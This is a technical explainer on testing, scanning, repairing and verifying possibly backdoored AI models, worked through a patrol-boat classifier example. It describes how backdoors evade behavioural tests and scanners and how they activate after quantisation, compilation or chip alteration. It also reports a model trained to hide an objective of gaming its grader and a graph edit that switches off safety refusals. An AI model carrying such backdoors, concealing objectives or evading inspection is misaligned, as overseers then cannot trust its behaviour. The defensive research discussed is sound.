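| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance of including a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 63% |
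| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 95% |

The computer could easily process three million pictures, but someone has to label them first. At ten seconds a picture, labeling would take one person more than four working years.

Even the 0.1 per cent bound is hard to achieve, because it requires 3,000 tests without a failure. The boat's classifier gets 2 per cent of vessels wrong without any sabotage, so it would make about 60 errors in 3,000 pictures. Testers must therefore define a narrower kind of error that a sound model should never make, such as calling a launch a fishing boat in a close, clear picture. They then need 3,000 close, clear pictures of launches, and the pictures must be independent. If they are video frames of just 30 launches, they are worth little more than 30 tests, and the bound is close to 10 per cent.

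The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test pictures. For those inputs, the backdoor raises the failure rate by the frequency of the trigger multiplied by the chance that it works. A yellow square that appears on one vessel in a million and always works adds 0.0001 per cent, far too little for 3,000 tests to reveal. If a smuggler deliberately paints the square on his launch, the bound does not cover that launch, and the model will fail on it every time.

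Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* likens hidden behaviour in military models to malware that stays quiet when it detects a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. A backdoor like the boat's doesn't need to detect the test, because it stays inactive until the model sees a yellow square, and the testers haven't shown it one. Disguising the test as a real mission therefore wouldn't expose it.

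### The undetectability theorem

Longer tests would not expose a backdoor planted by a sufficiently skilled attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays a dishonest outside company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any input slightly and make the classifier give the answer it wants. The paper defines such a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from one produced by honest training. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

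"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first considers a tester who can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the model. It proves that if one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that this tester cannot detect to the model produced by any training procedure. One-way functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and digital signatures also depend on their existence. The backdoor's trigger works like a digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

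In the second theorem, the tester also has the weights and the training data. The theorem covers a much narrower class of model, called random Fourier features, in which the first layer of weights comes from a random number generator and training adjusts only the last layer. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The attacker follows the training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The researchers prove a similar result for another simple network under a different hardness assumption.

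An acceptance test on the boat's classifier consists of inputs and answers, so the first theorem applies, and a sufficiently skilled malicious supplier could defeat any practical amount of behavioural testing. But the depot also holds the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide their first construction from someone who examines the network. Their second theorem does not cover a classifier whose layers were all trained, so it does not settle whether a scanner could find a backdoor in the boat's file.

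The theorems also assume an attacker who runs the training, and who therefore has far more power than someone who slips a few pictures into a collection. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably not meet their stronger definition. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a preprint from October, argues that backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned examples can never have cryptographic protection. If training can learn the trigger condition from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of examples can repeat the training and learn it too.

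Kaneko's result is about identifying a trigger, not detecting that one exists. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which in practice come from deliberately trying to provoke it or from analysing an incident afterwards. The depot has no incident to analyse, so it would have to start by trying to provoke the backdoor.

An undetectable backdoor may still be neutralised. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a method that adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers, so that a small change to the input loses its effect. However, the noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. The method offers the boat little protection against a yellow square on the bow, which is a large, visible change. Further training may also fail to remove a backdoor. The researchers prove that an attacker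 can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under the standard training method.

### What better tests and data can do

Few attackers are likely to use anything so elaborate, and testers can make simpler attacks harder to hide by red-teaming. This means playing the attacker and searching for inputs that make the model fail, instead of drawing inputs at random. In the boat example, testers could add squares, stripes, flags and tarpaulins to pictures of launches and see whether any of them changes the model's answer.

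Suppose testers prepare 500 markings and put each on 20 launches. That makes 10,000 tests, the same number that had a 1 per cent chance of including the one-in-a-million trigger by luck. If the yellow square is among the markings and works only half the time, the chance that all 20 tests miss it is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If the testers didn't think of anything like the yellow square, the 10,000 tests will probably find nothing.

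Testers can use their knowledge of the mission to choose which triggers to try. A trigger is useful to a smuggler only if he can display it at sea and it is visible to the camera from a distance, in glare and spray. This rules out many subtle patterns that would work in a laboratory. A trigger that works in varied conditions may also respond to near matches, which gives testers more chances to find it. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor worked just as well on file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text.

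Dates are easier to cover because the depot can set the clock forward and repeat the language model's tests for each month of its planned service. This would expose a backdoor like the one Pallakonda and colleagues built if the tests include tasks that activate it. All these tests should use the final compressed file, because some backdoors appear only after compression.

Controlling the training data makes poisoning harder at an earlier stage. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned samples into the training set, not producing enough of them.

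One person at the boat's supplier could check 5,000 ship pictures at ten seconds each in about 14 hours, and a trained eye can see that a launch labelled "fishing boat" is a mistake. Nobody at the supplier can check by hand the pictures used to train the general image model it started from, or the web text used to train the depot's language model. Filtering software can process that much text, but Hu and colleagues warn that it would have to catch nearly all the poison, some of which looks like ordinary prose. Clarke and colleagues found that an example's effect depends on the other examples around it, which is another weakness of checking examples one by one.

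Attackers also have to avoid using too much poison. Among the models that Pallakonda and colleagues successfully backdoored, 31 of the 36 trained with no more poisoned examples than clean ones misbehaved on at most 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples stayed within that limit. The other 20 would have been much more likely to fail an ordinary acceptance test.

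Red-teaming and careful data collection are therefore worth doing, especially against an attacker with limited access, but unlike random sampling, they don't give a numerical estimate of the remaining risk. A supplier can report how many markings it tried, but it can't calculate the probability that the attacker chose one it didn't try.

### Why the backdoor stays

Inference at sea uses the classifier's weights without changing them, and the boat has neither a training program to correct them nor a source of correct answers to learn from. Souly and colleagues saw one backdoor weaken under further training on clean data, but the boat does no such training at sea.

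Patrols don't expose the fault either if no vessel carries the yellow square. At 40 vessels a day, the boat reports 1,200 in 30 days, but all of those reports test the classifier on ordinary inputs. They can justify more confidence in how it handles ordinary traffic, but they provide no evidence about how it responds to the square. People may still relax their checks. Pallakonda and colleagues describe users who review an agent's actions at first, then approve them automatically after a run of correct results.

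If the supplier builds next year's classifier by fine-tuning this year's, the backdoor may carry over. Training a new model on the same pictures may also plant the backdoor again. To get rid of it, the supplier would have to find the bad pictures or stop using the source they came from, but the supplier has no reason to look for them if the model passes its tests.

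## Can a backdoor be found by examining the model itself?

The depot has the classifier's file as well as its answers, so it can examine the weights and the calculations they produce. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malicious code in a model's file is a separate problem from a backdoor in its weights, so malware scanners can't replace this inspection.

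Researchers can look for a backdoor by searching for its trigger, comparing the suspect model with models known to be clean or backdoored, monitoring its internal activity, or, if it is a language model, getting it to reproduce its poisoned training text. Each method finds some backdoors, but none can show that a model is free of them.

### Searching for the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests an image classifier for backdoors. For each category, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier put pictures of everything else into that category. It then checks whether one category needs a much smaller patch than the rest, which would suggest a backdoor. A small yellow square may be enough to make a backdoored classifier call every vessel a fishing boat, whereas fooling a sound classifier in this way would require altering a large part of each picture.

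The patch has a pattern Δ, which sets the colours, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). A pixel x becomes:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Over a set of clean pictures, the program adjusts m and Δ to minimise:

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's answer for the patched picture, and y is the category under test. The error ℓ is large when the answer is some other category. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how much the patch's size counts. The program tunes λ so that the patch works on more than 99 per cent of the pictures. It needs some correctly labelled pictures, and the weights to work out which small change to the patch will help most.

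Suppose the boat's classifier has nine categories. The search returns patches of 300, 340, 360, 380, 400, 420, 450 and 480 pixels for eight of them, but only 90 pixels for "fishing boat". The median size is 380, and the median distance from it is 40. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 59.3. The anomaly index for "fishing boat" is therefore (380 − 90) / 59.3, or 4.9. The next smallest patch has an index of 1.3. Wang and colleagues treat a small patch with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

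All six backdoored models scored above 3, and the clean versions scored below 2. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 categories, the test also flagged 23 categories that nobody had tampered with. Testing that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or about 15 seconds per category. Testing more complicated models, with 2,622 categories, could take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per category. At those rates, testing a nine-category classifier would take between two minutes and an hour and a half.

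The test assumes that the trigger is small and works on any picture, and that most categories are unaffected. On a road-sign model, the test stopped working once the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the picture. It can also miss a backdoor that makes the model label launches as fishing boats but doesn't affect tankers, which would be enough for a smuggler. To find that kind of backdoor, the program has to search separately for each pair of original and target categories, which takes 72 searches instead of nine. The depot would also have to adapt the test because its patch stays in one place in the picture, while a square on a bow moves with the vessel.

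The search can also raise false alarms or miss real triggers. *Pick Your Poison* describes patches that worked almost perfectly for categories nobody had poisoned, and searches that got stuck before they found a real trigger. In one case, the reconstructed patch for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so it showed only what the model had learned about airplanes.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe a related problem, which they call natural Trojans. A model can learn a false shortcut without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass. If most fishing boats in the supplier's pictures had orange floats on deck, an untampered classifier might label any launch with orange floats a fishing boat, and the search could flag it. The depot would still want to know, because a smuggler could use orange floats to make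 a launch register as a fishing boat.

### Comparing the model with known examples

Another approach is to train a second model to recognise backdoored ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones for the same task as the suspect model, with triggers of random shape, position and strength. They ran ten inputs through each model and trained a small "meta-classifier" to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. The training also adjusted the ten inputs to separate the groups as well as possible. An inspector can then check the suspect model without seeing its weights, by running the ten inputs through it and giving the outputs to the meta-classifier.

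The method had an average AUC of 97 per cent across image, speech, text and electricity-use tasks. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. In the same tests, Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 92 per cent on handwritten digits with a patch trigger, but 54 per cent on small colour photographs.

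Most of the work is in preparation. If a classifier like the boat's took ten minutes to train, training 4,096 of them on one machine would take 28 days. Xu and colleagues also got good results with 256 models, which would take less than two days. The models needn't be very accurate. Those for the colour photographs were right only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the clean models under inspection, because the researchers trained them on much less data. For the depot's language model, training even 256 comparison models would be far too expensive.

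The meta-classifier is trained on a range of backdoors that its designers chose, so it may miss an unfamiliar kind. BadBone, for example, is a backdoor that stays inactive until a customer adapts the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that the meta-classifier caught only some of the six models poisoned with BadBone, and that Neural Cleanse rated all six as clean.

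Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the suspect model's weights without running it, ideally by comparing them with the weights of a set of reference models. This is fast, but Reese and colleagues found it much less effective on large, complex models, where a backdoor's traces are too faint to stand out.

### Probing internal activations

As a model processes an input, each layer produces numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. Its designers record activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, find the combination of activations that best separates the two sets, and apply it to new inputs. A probe needs access to the model's internals but very little extra computing.

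*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes achieved an AUC above 99 per cent on sleeper agents, the deliberately backdoored language models from Anthropic's research. Some probes worked even though the contrasting prompts contained no information about the trigger. According to the paper, the result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

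The 99 per cent figure applies to individual inputs, not to whole models. A probe can detect a trigger taking effect, but only if someone supplies the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has prompts that set off the backdoor. A probe is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one at the depot.

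Being able to recognise a trigger also doesn't mean knowing how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger.

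### Extracting triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse can adjust a pixel slightly, but words have no such in-between values. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so a five-token trigger has over 10²² possibilities. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrow the search by exploiting the tendency of language models to memorise training text. Their scanner works in four steps:

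1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue writing, under 510 different settings for choosing the next word. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples this way.
2. It collects fragments that recur in the outputs.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary prompts and gives it a score, keeping the ten best candidates.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount.

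The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

L = average over prompts of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div)

L_attn measures attention, or how much the model draws on the fragment when it processes the rest of the prompt. The model handles a trigger almost separately from the rest, so this value is unusually low for one. L_ent measures how varied the possible outputs are, and a trigger tends to make them more predictable. L_div measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer when the fragment is present. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts, and a low total indicates a likely trigger.

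The scanner needs the model's files but no training, comparison models or advance knowledge of the trigger. It assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase and that the model learned it during fine-tuning. The second assumption would not hold for a backdoor planted in the web text on which the depot's model was first trained.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated a hostile sentence after a trigger and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On the models used for comparison, two earlier methods caught fewer backdoors than the scanner, and one of these methods worked only when the testers supplied the hidden behaviour.

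These are good results, but the evidence is narrow because the 47 models covered only two backdoors. Forty-one shared one trigger and one hostile sentence, and the other six shared another trigger and task. The clean sample is also small. By the calculation used for acceptance tests, no false alarms in 13 tries is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 21 per cent.

The fourth step also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. The team used one score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. If the depot's model gave the wrong tightening torque for one engine bolt, neither score would be likely to detect it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that users could design other scores, but they would need some idea of what to measure.

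An outside experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that poisoned text leaks out. Its backdoor responded to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise rather than to a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. The paper's method ranked that text second for suspicion, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. The experiment did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but it supports the Microsoft team's warning about triggers that vary.

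A backdoor can be easier to find if inexact versions of its trigger also activate it. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so a scanner need not recover the whole phrase. The researchers note that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact versions.

### Blind tests

In a fairer test, the searchers don't know which models have backdoors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) organised such tests in its TrojAI programme, which it announced in 2019 and concluded with a report in January 2026. Research teams built detectors, and NIST and other testers ran them on mixtures of clean and backdoored models. The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and later covered text, object detection, reinforcement learning and malware analysis. Large language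 models followed in 2024.

Reese and colleagues called trigger reconstruction "arguably the most successful approach" in these rounds, especially as the models grew. It took far more computing than weight analysis. A detector built for one field often failed in another, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work, so a good score on road-sign models is weak evidence that a detector will work on a language model.

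The programme is pessimistic about finding backdoors in language models. Reese and colleagues judge that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. Microsoft's scanner, published about two weeks later, is a partial exception because it avoids searching the whole vocabulary, but it does so by concentrating on fixed phrases.

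In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an exercise in which they trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams of human investigators to discover it. The objective was to exploit flaws in the automated system that graded the model's answers. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

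The depot would have the weights but probably not the training data. Its task would also be harder because the behaviour in Anthropic's exercise needed no rare trigger and the teams knew there was something to find.

### What an alarm or a clean scan means

Most models that the depot scans will probably be clean, and this affects how much it should trust an alarm. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90 per cent of backdoored models but also flags 5 per cent of clean ones. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

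| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All models | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8 per cent, are correct. Of the 94,915 models that raise no alarm, ten have a backdoor, or about 1 in 9,500. A model that raises no alarm is therefore less likely to have a backdoor than before the scan, by a factor of more than nine, but it was already very likely to be clean.

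Nobody knows the true rate of backdoored models, and it could be much higher for a supplier that a hostile state targets. If one model in ten had a backdoor, two thirds of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. A model that passed the scan would still have about a 1.2 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, which is higher than the risk before any scan in the first example.

A second scanner helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, alarms from two equally good, independent scanners would raise the probability of a backdoor to about 24 per cent. But two scanners that look for small patches may make the same mistake on the same orange floats, and then the second alarm adds little.

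An alarm from a trigger search is easier to check than one from a meta-classifier, because it comes with a candidate trigger. The depot can add the candidate patch to new pictures of launches, or paint it on a real launch, and see whether the classifier's answer changes. If it does, the classifier has a dangerous weakness, whether or not someone planted it. A meta-classifier produces only a score, so the inspector still has to find out what is wrong.

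These calculations assume that real backdoors resemble the ones used to test the scanner. Suppose that the scanner flags any other backdoor no more often than it flags a clean model. If only half of real backdoors resemble the test ones, its detection rate falls from 90 to 47.5 per cent, and a clean scan lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1 in 1,800. If none do, the risk after a clean scan is still 1 in 1,000.

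An attacker can make this mismatch more likely by running a published scanner on the poisoned model and changing the backdoor until the scanner no longer flags it. Xu and colleagues tested a strong version of this threat, in which the attacker knew how their system worked. They kept its AUC at about 90 per cent by choosing part of the system at random for each inspection. This result is encouraging for small classifiers, but the researchers tested only attacks they had devised themselves, and the undetectability theorem shows that for some models no efficient inspection can succeed.

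Detection rates from planted backdoors are therefore best read as a measure of how well a scanner works against familiar methods. A scanner may well catch an attacker who reuses a published technique, but nobody has a reliable detection rate for backdoors designed to evade the scanner.

### Removing a backdoor

If the depot finds a trigger, it can try to repair the model by pruning (switching off) the neurons that respond to the trigger. When Wang and colleagues pruned 30 per cent of the neurons in one layer of a road-sign model, the trigger almost stopped working, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about five percentage points.

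The same treatment on a face-recognition model shows that a repair can appear to work while the backdoor remains. After pruning, the researchers' reconstructed trigger succeeded only 10.1 per cent of the time, but the attacker's original trigger still succeeded 87.3 per cent of the time. The researchers had the original trigger to test, but the depot would have only the reconstruction and would wrongly conclude that most of the danger had gone.

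Further training worked better in these experiments. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to some of the training pictures, kept the correct labels, and trained each model for one more pass. The original trigger's success rate fell to 6.7 per cent or less in all six models. Training on clean pictures alone left the success rate above 93 per cent in the four models backdoored with poisoned data, so the repair depended on having a good reconstruction.

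One approach for language models, latent adversarial training, doesn't require the trigger. It disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a targeted version that improved backdoor removal in the models its developers tested. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and caution that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

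To show that a repair has worked, the depot would first need to put the known trigger on many new pictures. If the model gets all of 300 independent pictures right, the trigger probably still works less than 1 per cent of the time. That result doesn't show whether other triggers work. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful responses in backdoored language models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The tests should therefore also vary the trigger's colour, shape and position or, for a language model, its wording.

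The depot should also search again after the repair, preferably by another method. When Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for the same category, one round of detection and repair dealt with only one of them. Three rounds brought the success rate of all nine below 5 per cent.

A control experiment would provide stronger evidence. One group plants several kinds of backdoor in copies of a clean model and keeps the triggers secret. A second group repairs the copies, and the first group then tries the original triggers. If two of ten triggers still work, the depot can roughly estimate how often its procedure fails, at least for those kinds of backdoor. The depot would also need to repeat the full acceptance test, since a repair can reduce accuracy on ordinary vessels.

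Replacing a backdoored model is often better than trying to remove the backdoor. IARPA pursued removal because discarding a large, expensive model can be impractical, but the boat's classifier is small, and its supplier could train another from different pictures. The depot could replace the language model with one from an unrelated publisher. The replacement would also need scanning, but it would have no known backdoor.

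### Why the depot should do the inspection

A trigger search is better run at the depot than on the boat. The boat's computer is chosen to run a compressed classifier on limited power, and it has to keep classifying pictures from the camera. The search runs the model thousands of times and works backwards through its calculations after each run. The depot already has a machine that can run a 14 GB language model, so it can easily scan a 50 MB classifier.

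The depot can also keep reference material for the inspection, including labelled pictures, earlier approved versions of the classifier, and models with known backdoors for checking that the scanner still works. It has days or weeks before a departure to follow up an alarm. If it scans 20 clean files a year with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it should expect about one false alarm a year and plan for the delay.

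The supplier should run the same scans, but the depot can't rely on the results if the supplier is dishonest or someone changes the file on the way. The scanning software and its updates also arrive by courier. Anyone who can tamper with the scanner can make it pass a bad model, so the depot needs to check where its tools came from as carefully as it checks the classifier.

If the depot gets an alarm, it can still delay the boat or load an older classifier before it leaves.

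## Is the model that was tested the model that runs?

Tests and scans check one file, but the boat may run a different one. Suppose the supplier is short of time and gets the classifier approved right after its first training, when the file is still 200 MB. The approved file may then go through five steps before it runs on the boat.

| Step | What it does to the file | How the answers may change |
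|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Trains the model further on pictures from the boat's patrol area | New errors on vessels missing from those pictures |
| Pruning | Removes weights that seem to contribute little | Rare vessels may have depended on them |
| Quantisation | Rounds each weight so that it fits in one byte | All the scores shift slightly |
| Export | Rewrites the model in a format that other programs can read | The export tool may mistranslate an operation |
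| Compilation | Turns the model into instructions for the boat's chip | Calculations in a different order give slightly different scores |

Every step produces new bytes, so the approved file's hash won't match any later version, even if the conversion was honest.

Conversion can also go wrong without an attacker. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) cites a study of the optimiser for ONNX, a common export format. In that study, which covered more than 500 models, about 9 per cent of the optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model, and accuracy changed in nearly 30 per cent of the classification networks.

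### What rounding does

Suppose quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, which removes the difference between them. Weights of 0.34 and 0.36 become 0.3 and 0.4, which increases the difference from 0.02 to 0.1. A hundred weights of 0.34 add up to 34 and a hundred of 0.36 to 36, but after rounding the totals are 30 and 40, so the gap grows from 2 to 10. If the model's answer depends on that gap, tests run before rounding don't establish what the model will do afterwards.

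In practice, the steps are usually finer. One common method for one-byte weights sets the step to the largest weight divided by 127, so if the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01. Rounding moves some weights up and others down, and in an ordinary model the errors largely cancel.

In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) studied models built to misbehave after quantisation. As they gradually moved the weights from their original values to their rounded ones, the models' behaviour changed gradually from harmless to malicious.

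### Behaviour that appears only after conversion

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) describes an image classifier whose backdoor was inactive at 32 bits per weight but worked more than 90 per cent of the time after quantisation to 8 bits. The boat's supplier makes the same reduction. The attacker has to control the original model's training or weights, but can leave the conversion to an honest supplier.

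*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor in general image models before and after they were adapted to a specific task. Before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.10 per cent of the time on one model, the same rate as on a clean model. After adaptation, success rates reached about 99 per cent. The attacker has to supply the general model and know roughly what the customer will use it for. Adaptation in this experiment meant learning a border to add to each picture, with the model's weights left unchanged. The supplier fine-tuned the boat's classifier, which changes the weights, so the result may not apply to it. Help Net Security reports no known use of the attack in deployed systems.

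An exported model includes a computation graph, which lists the operations to perform with the weights. Schulz and colleagues altered the graphs of two language models so that a secret phrase switched off their safety refusals. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0 to 62 per cent in one model and to 70 per cent in the other. Anyone who can edit the exported file could make such a change, and a hash of the weights alone would not reveal it.

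*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and an altered chip. Without the chip, the model put at most 0.6 per cent of triggered pictures in the attacker's category, and Neural Cleanse found nothing. With the chip, the rate was 93 to 100 per cent. The attacker needs access to both the weights and the chip's design or manufacture. The researchers considered only specialised AI chips, so a boat with a widely sold general-purpose processor falls outside their scenario.

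### Testing the final file on the final hardware

The most direct remedy is to test the exact file that the boat will load, on the same kind of computer. The depot would need a spare onboard computer and a way to feed it stored pictures instead of live ones from the camera. At one picture a second, 10,000 pictures take less than three hours. Some of the tests should run on the boat's own computer, because if one of its chips has been altered, a spare from another batch might not have the same alteration.

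This works well when quantisation is the only trigger. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, tested a three-billion-weight language model that complied with none of their harmful requests before quantisation and 82 per cent of them afterwards. Ten such requests to the quantised version would almost certainly expose it. Image classifiers are harder to check because the backdoor may need both quantisation and a trigger in the picture. The depot therefore has to repeat its painted-marking tests on the final file, with the same risk of missing the yellow square.

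An altered chip is harder still to expose. Amgain and colleagues tried two detectors that need only a device's inputs and outputs, and neither could reliably identify triggered pictures, even with the chip active. An altered chip can also count inferences and activate only after a set number. If that number is a million, the chip will behave normally throughout a 10,000-picture test and, at one picture a second, become dangerous on the boat's twelfth day at sea.

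Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, recommends inspecting the finished silicon and monitoring the model while it runs, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*. The added circuits took up no more than about 0.1 per cent of the chip's area, so an inspection would have to detect very small changes. The team considered hardware tests impractical but did not try any.

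Scanning the final file is less reliable than testing it. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) ran five detection methods on two backdoored classifiers. At full precision, only Neural Cleanse detected the backdoors, and it did so in both classifiers. After 8-bit quantisation, no method detected either backdoor, although both still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. On one model, Neural Cleanse had found a patch size of 215.6 for the attacker's category, against a median of 282.1. After quantisation it returned 27.9 for every category, so the attacker's category no longer stood out. Pandey and Ye think rounding removes the gradual changes that the search depends on.

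They advise scanning before quantisation, but a scan at that stage would miss a backdoor that becomes active only afterwards. The depot could scan the original and then a copy of the converted model with its rounded weights stored as four-byte numbers again. The copy keeps the rounded values but lets the scan make small adjustments as it searches. Pandey and Ye simulated 4-bit weights in much this way, and Neural Cleanse caught the backdoor in a road-sign model but missed the one in the other model, whose accuracy had fallen from 90.8 to 52.7 per cent. The study gives good reason for caution, but it covered only two models and one kind of attack, so it can't reliably show how often scans fail.

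### Comparing the converted model with the original

The depot can also run the same pictures through the original and the converted model. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, distinguish three standards for such a comparison:

- **Semantic equivalence:** both versions give identical scores for every possible input.
- **Decision equivalence:** both choose the same category for every possible input, though the scores may differ.
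- **Observable decision equivalence:** both choose the same category for every input in a sample.

In practice, testers can establish only the third. Chen and colleagues compiled three classifiers with three compilers on two kinds of processor and ran 100 pictures through each version. The categories matched every time, although the scores always differed by less than a millionth. The differences arise because a compiler may replace (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are equal in algebra, but a computer rounds after each operation, so they can give slightly different results.

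This comparison doesn't need labelled pictures, so the depot can run it on a million pictures from earlier patrols. That would take about 14 hours at 20 pictures a second.

The depot has to decide in advance how much the converted model's answers may differ from the original's. If the original scores a vessel 0.48 for "launch" and 0.47 for "fishing boat", rounding can change the answer by lowering the first score by 0.006 and raising the second by as much, which is no cause for alarm. If the original scored "launch" at 0.95 and the converted model answers "fishing boat", rounding is unlikely to be the cause. A sensible rule might allow different answers on up to 0.5 per cent of pictures where the original's lead was under 0.1, and require an investigation of any changed answer where the lead was larger. The depot can set these limits by converting an older, trusted classifier in the same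 way and measuring how much its answers change.

Like any comparison with a reference copy, this one doesn't reveal poisoning in the original. It can also miss a backdoor that conversion activates. Chen and colleagues built models whose triggers worked no more often than chance before compilation, but almost every time after official, unmodified compilers had converted them. Four detectors found no backdoors in the models before compilation, and the compiled and uncompiled versions agreed on at least 99.9 per cent of ordinary pictures. The comparison should therefore include the depot's pictures of launches with painted markings.

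Chen's team also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, with no attacker involved. In 31 of them, they found patterns that made the compiled version give a different answer from the original at least 80 per cent of the time. The team started with pictures they had adjusted until the top two scores were nearly equal, so the 31 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often a boat would meet such a case. The result does show that the two versions can agree on a sample of inputs and still differ on others.

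Seo and colleagues made a more detailed comparison, one component at a time. They gave each component of the original and quantised models the same input and measured how much the outputs differed. Models with a hidden response to quantisation showed larger differences than clean ones, in a more regular pattern, even on harmless prompts. This could help the depot because it doesn't require the trigger. However, the researchers had clean models for comparison, which the depot may not have. They also used the differences to repair models rather than to detect bad ones.

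Their repair adds a small correction to each component. In the model that had complied with 82 per cent of harmful requests, it reduced compliance to zero. A compact version of the correction increased memory use by about 3.2 per cent. If the depot compressed its language model to half a byte per weight, the file would be 3.5 GB and the correction about 110 MB. The method assumes that the original model behaves well, so it would preserve any ordinary backdoor in that model.

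Yang, Tsai and Yu instead adjust the weights before rounding them. If Q(W) is the rounded version of the weights W, the adjusted weights are:

W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

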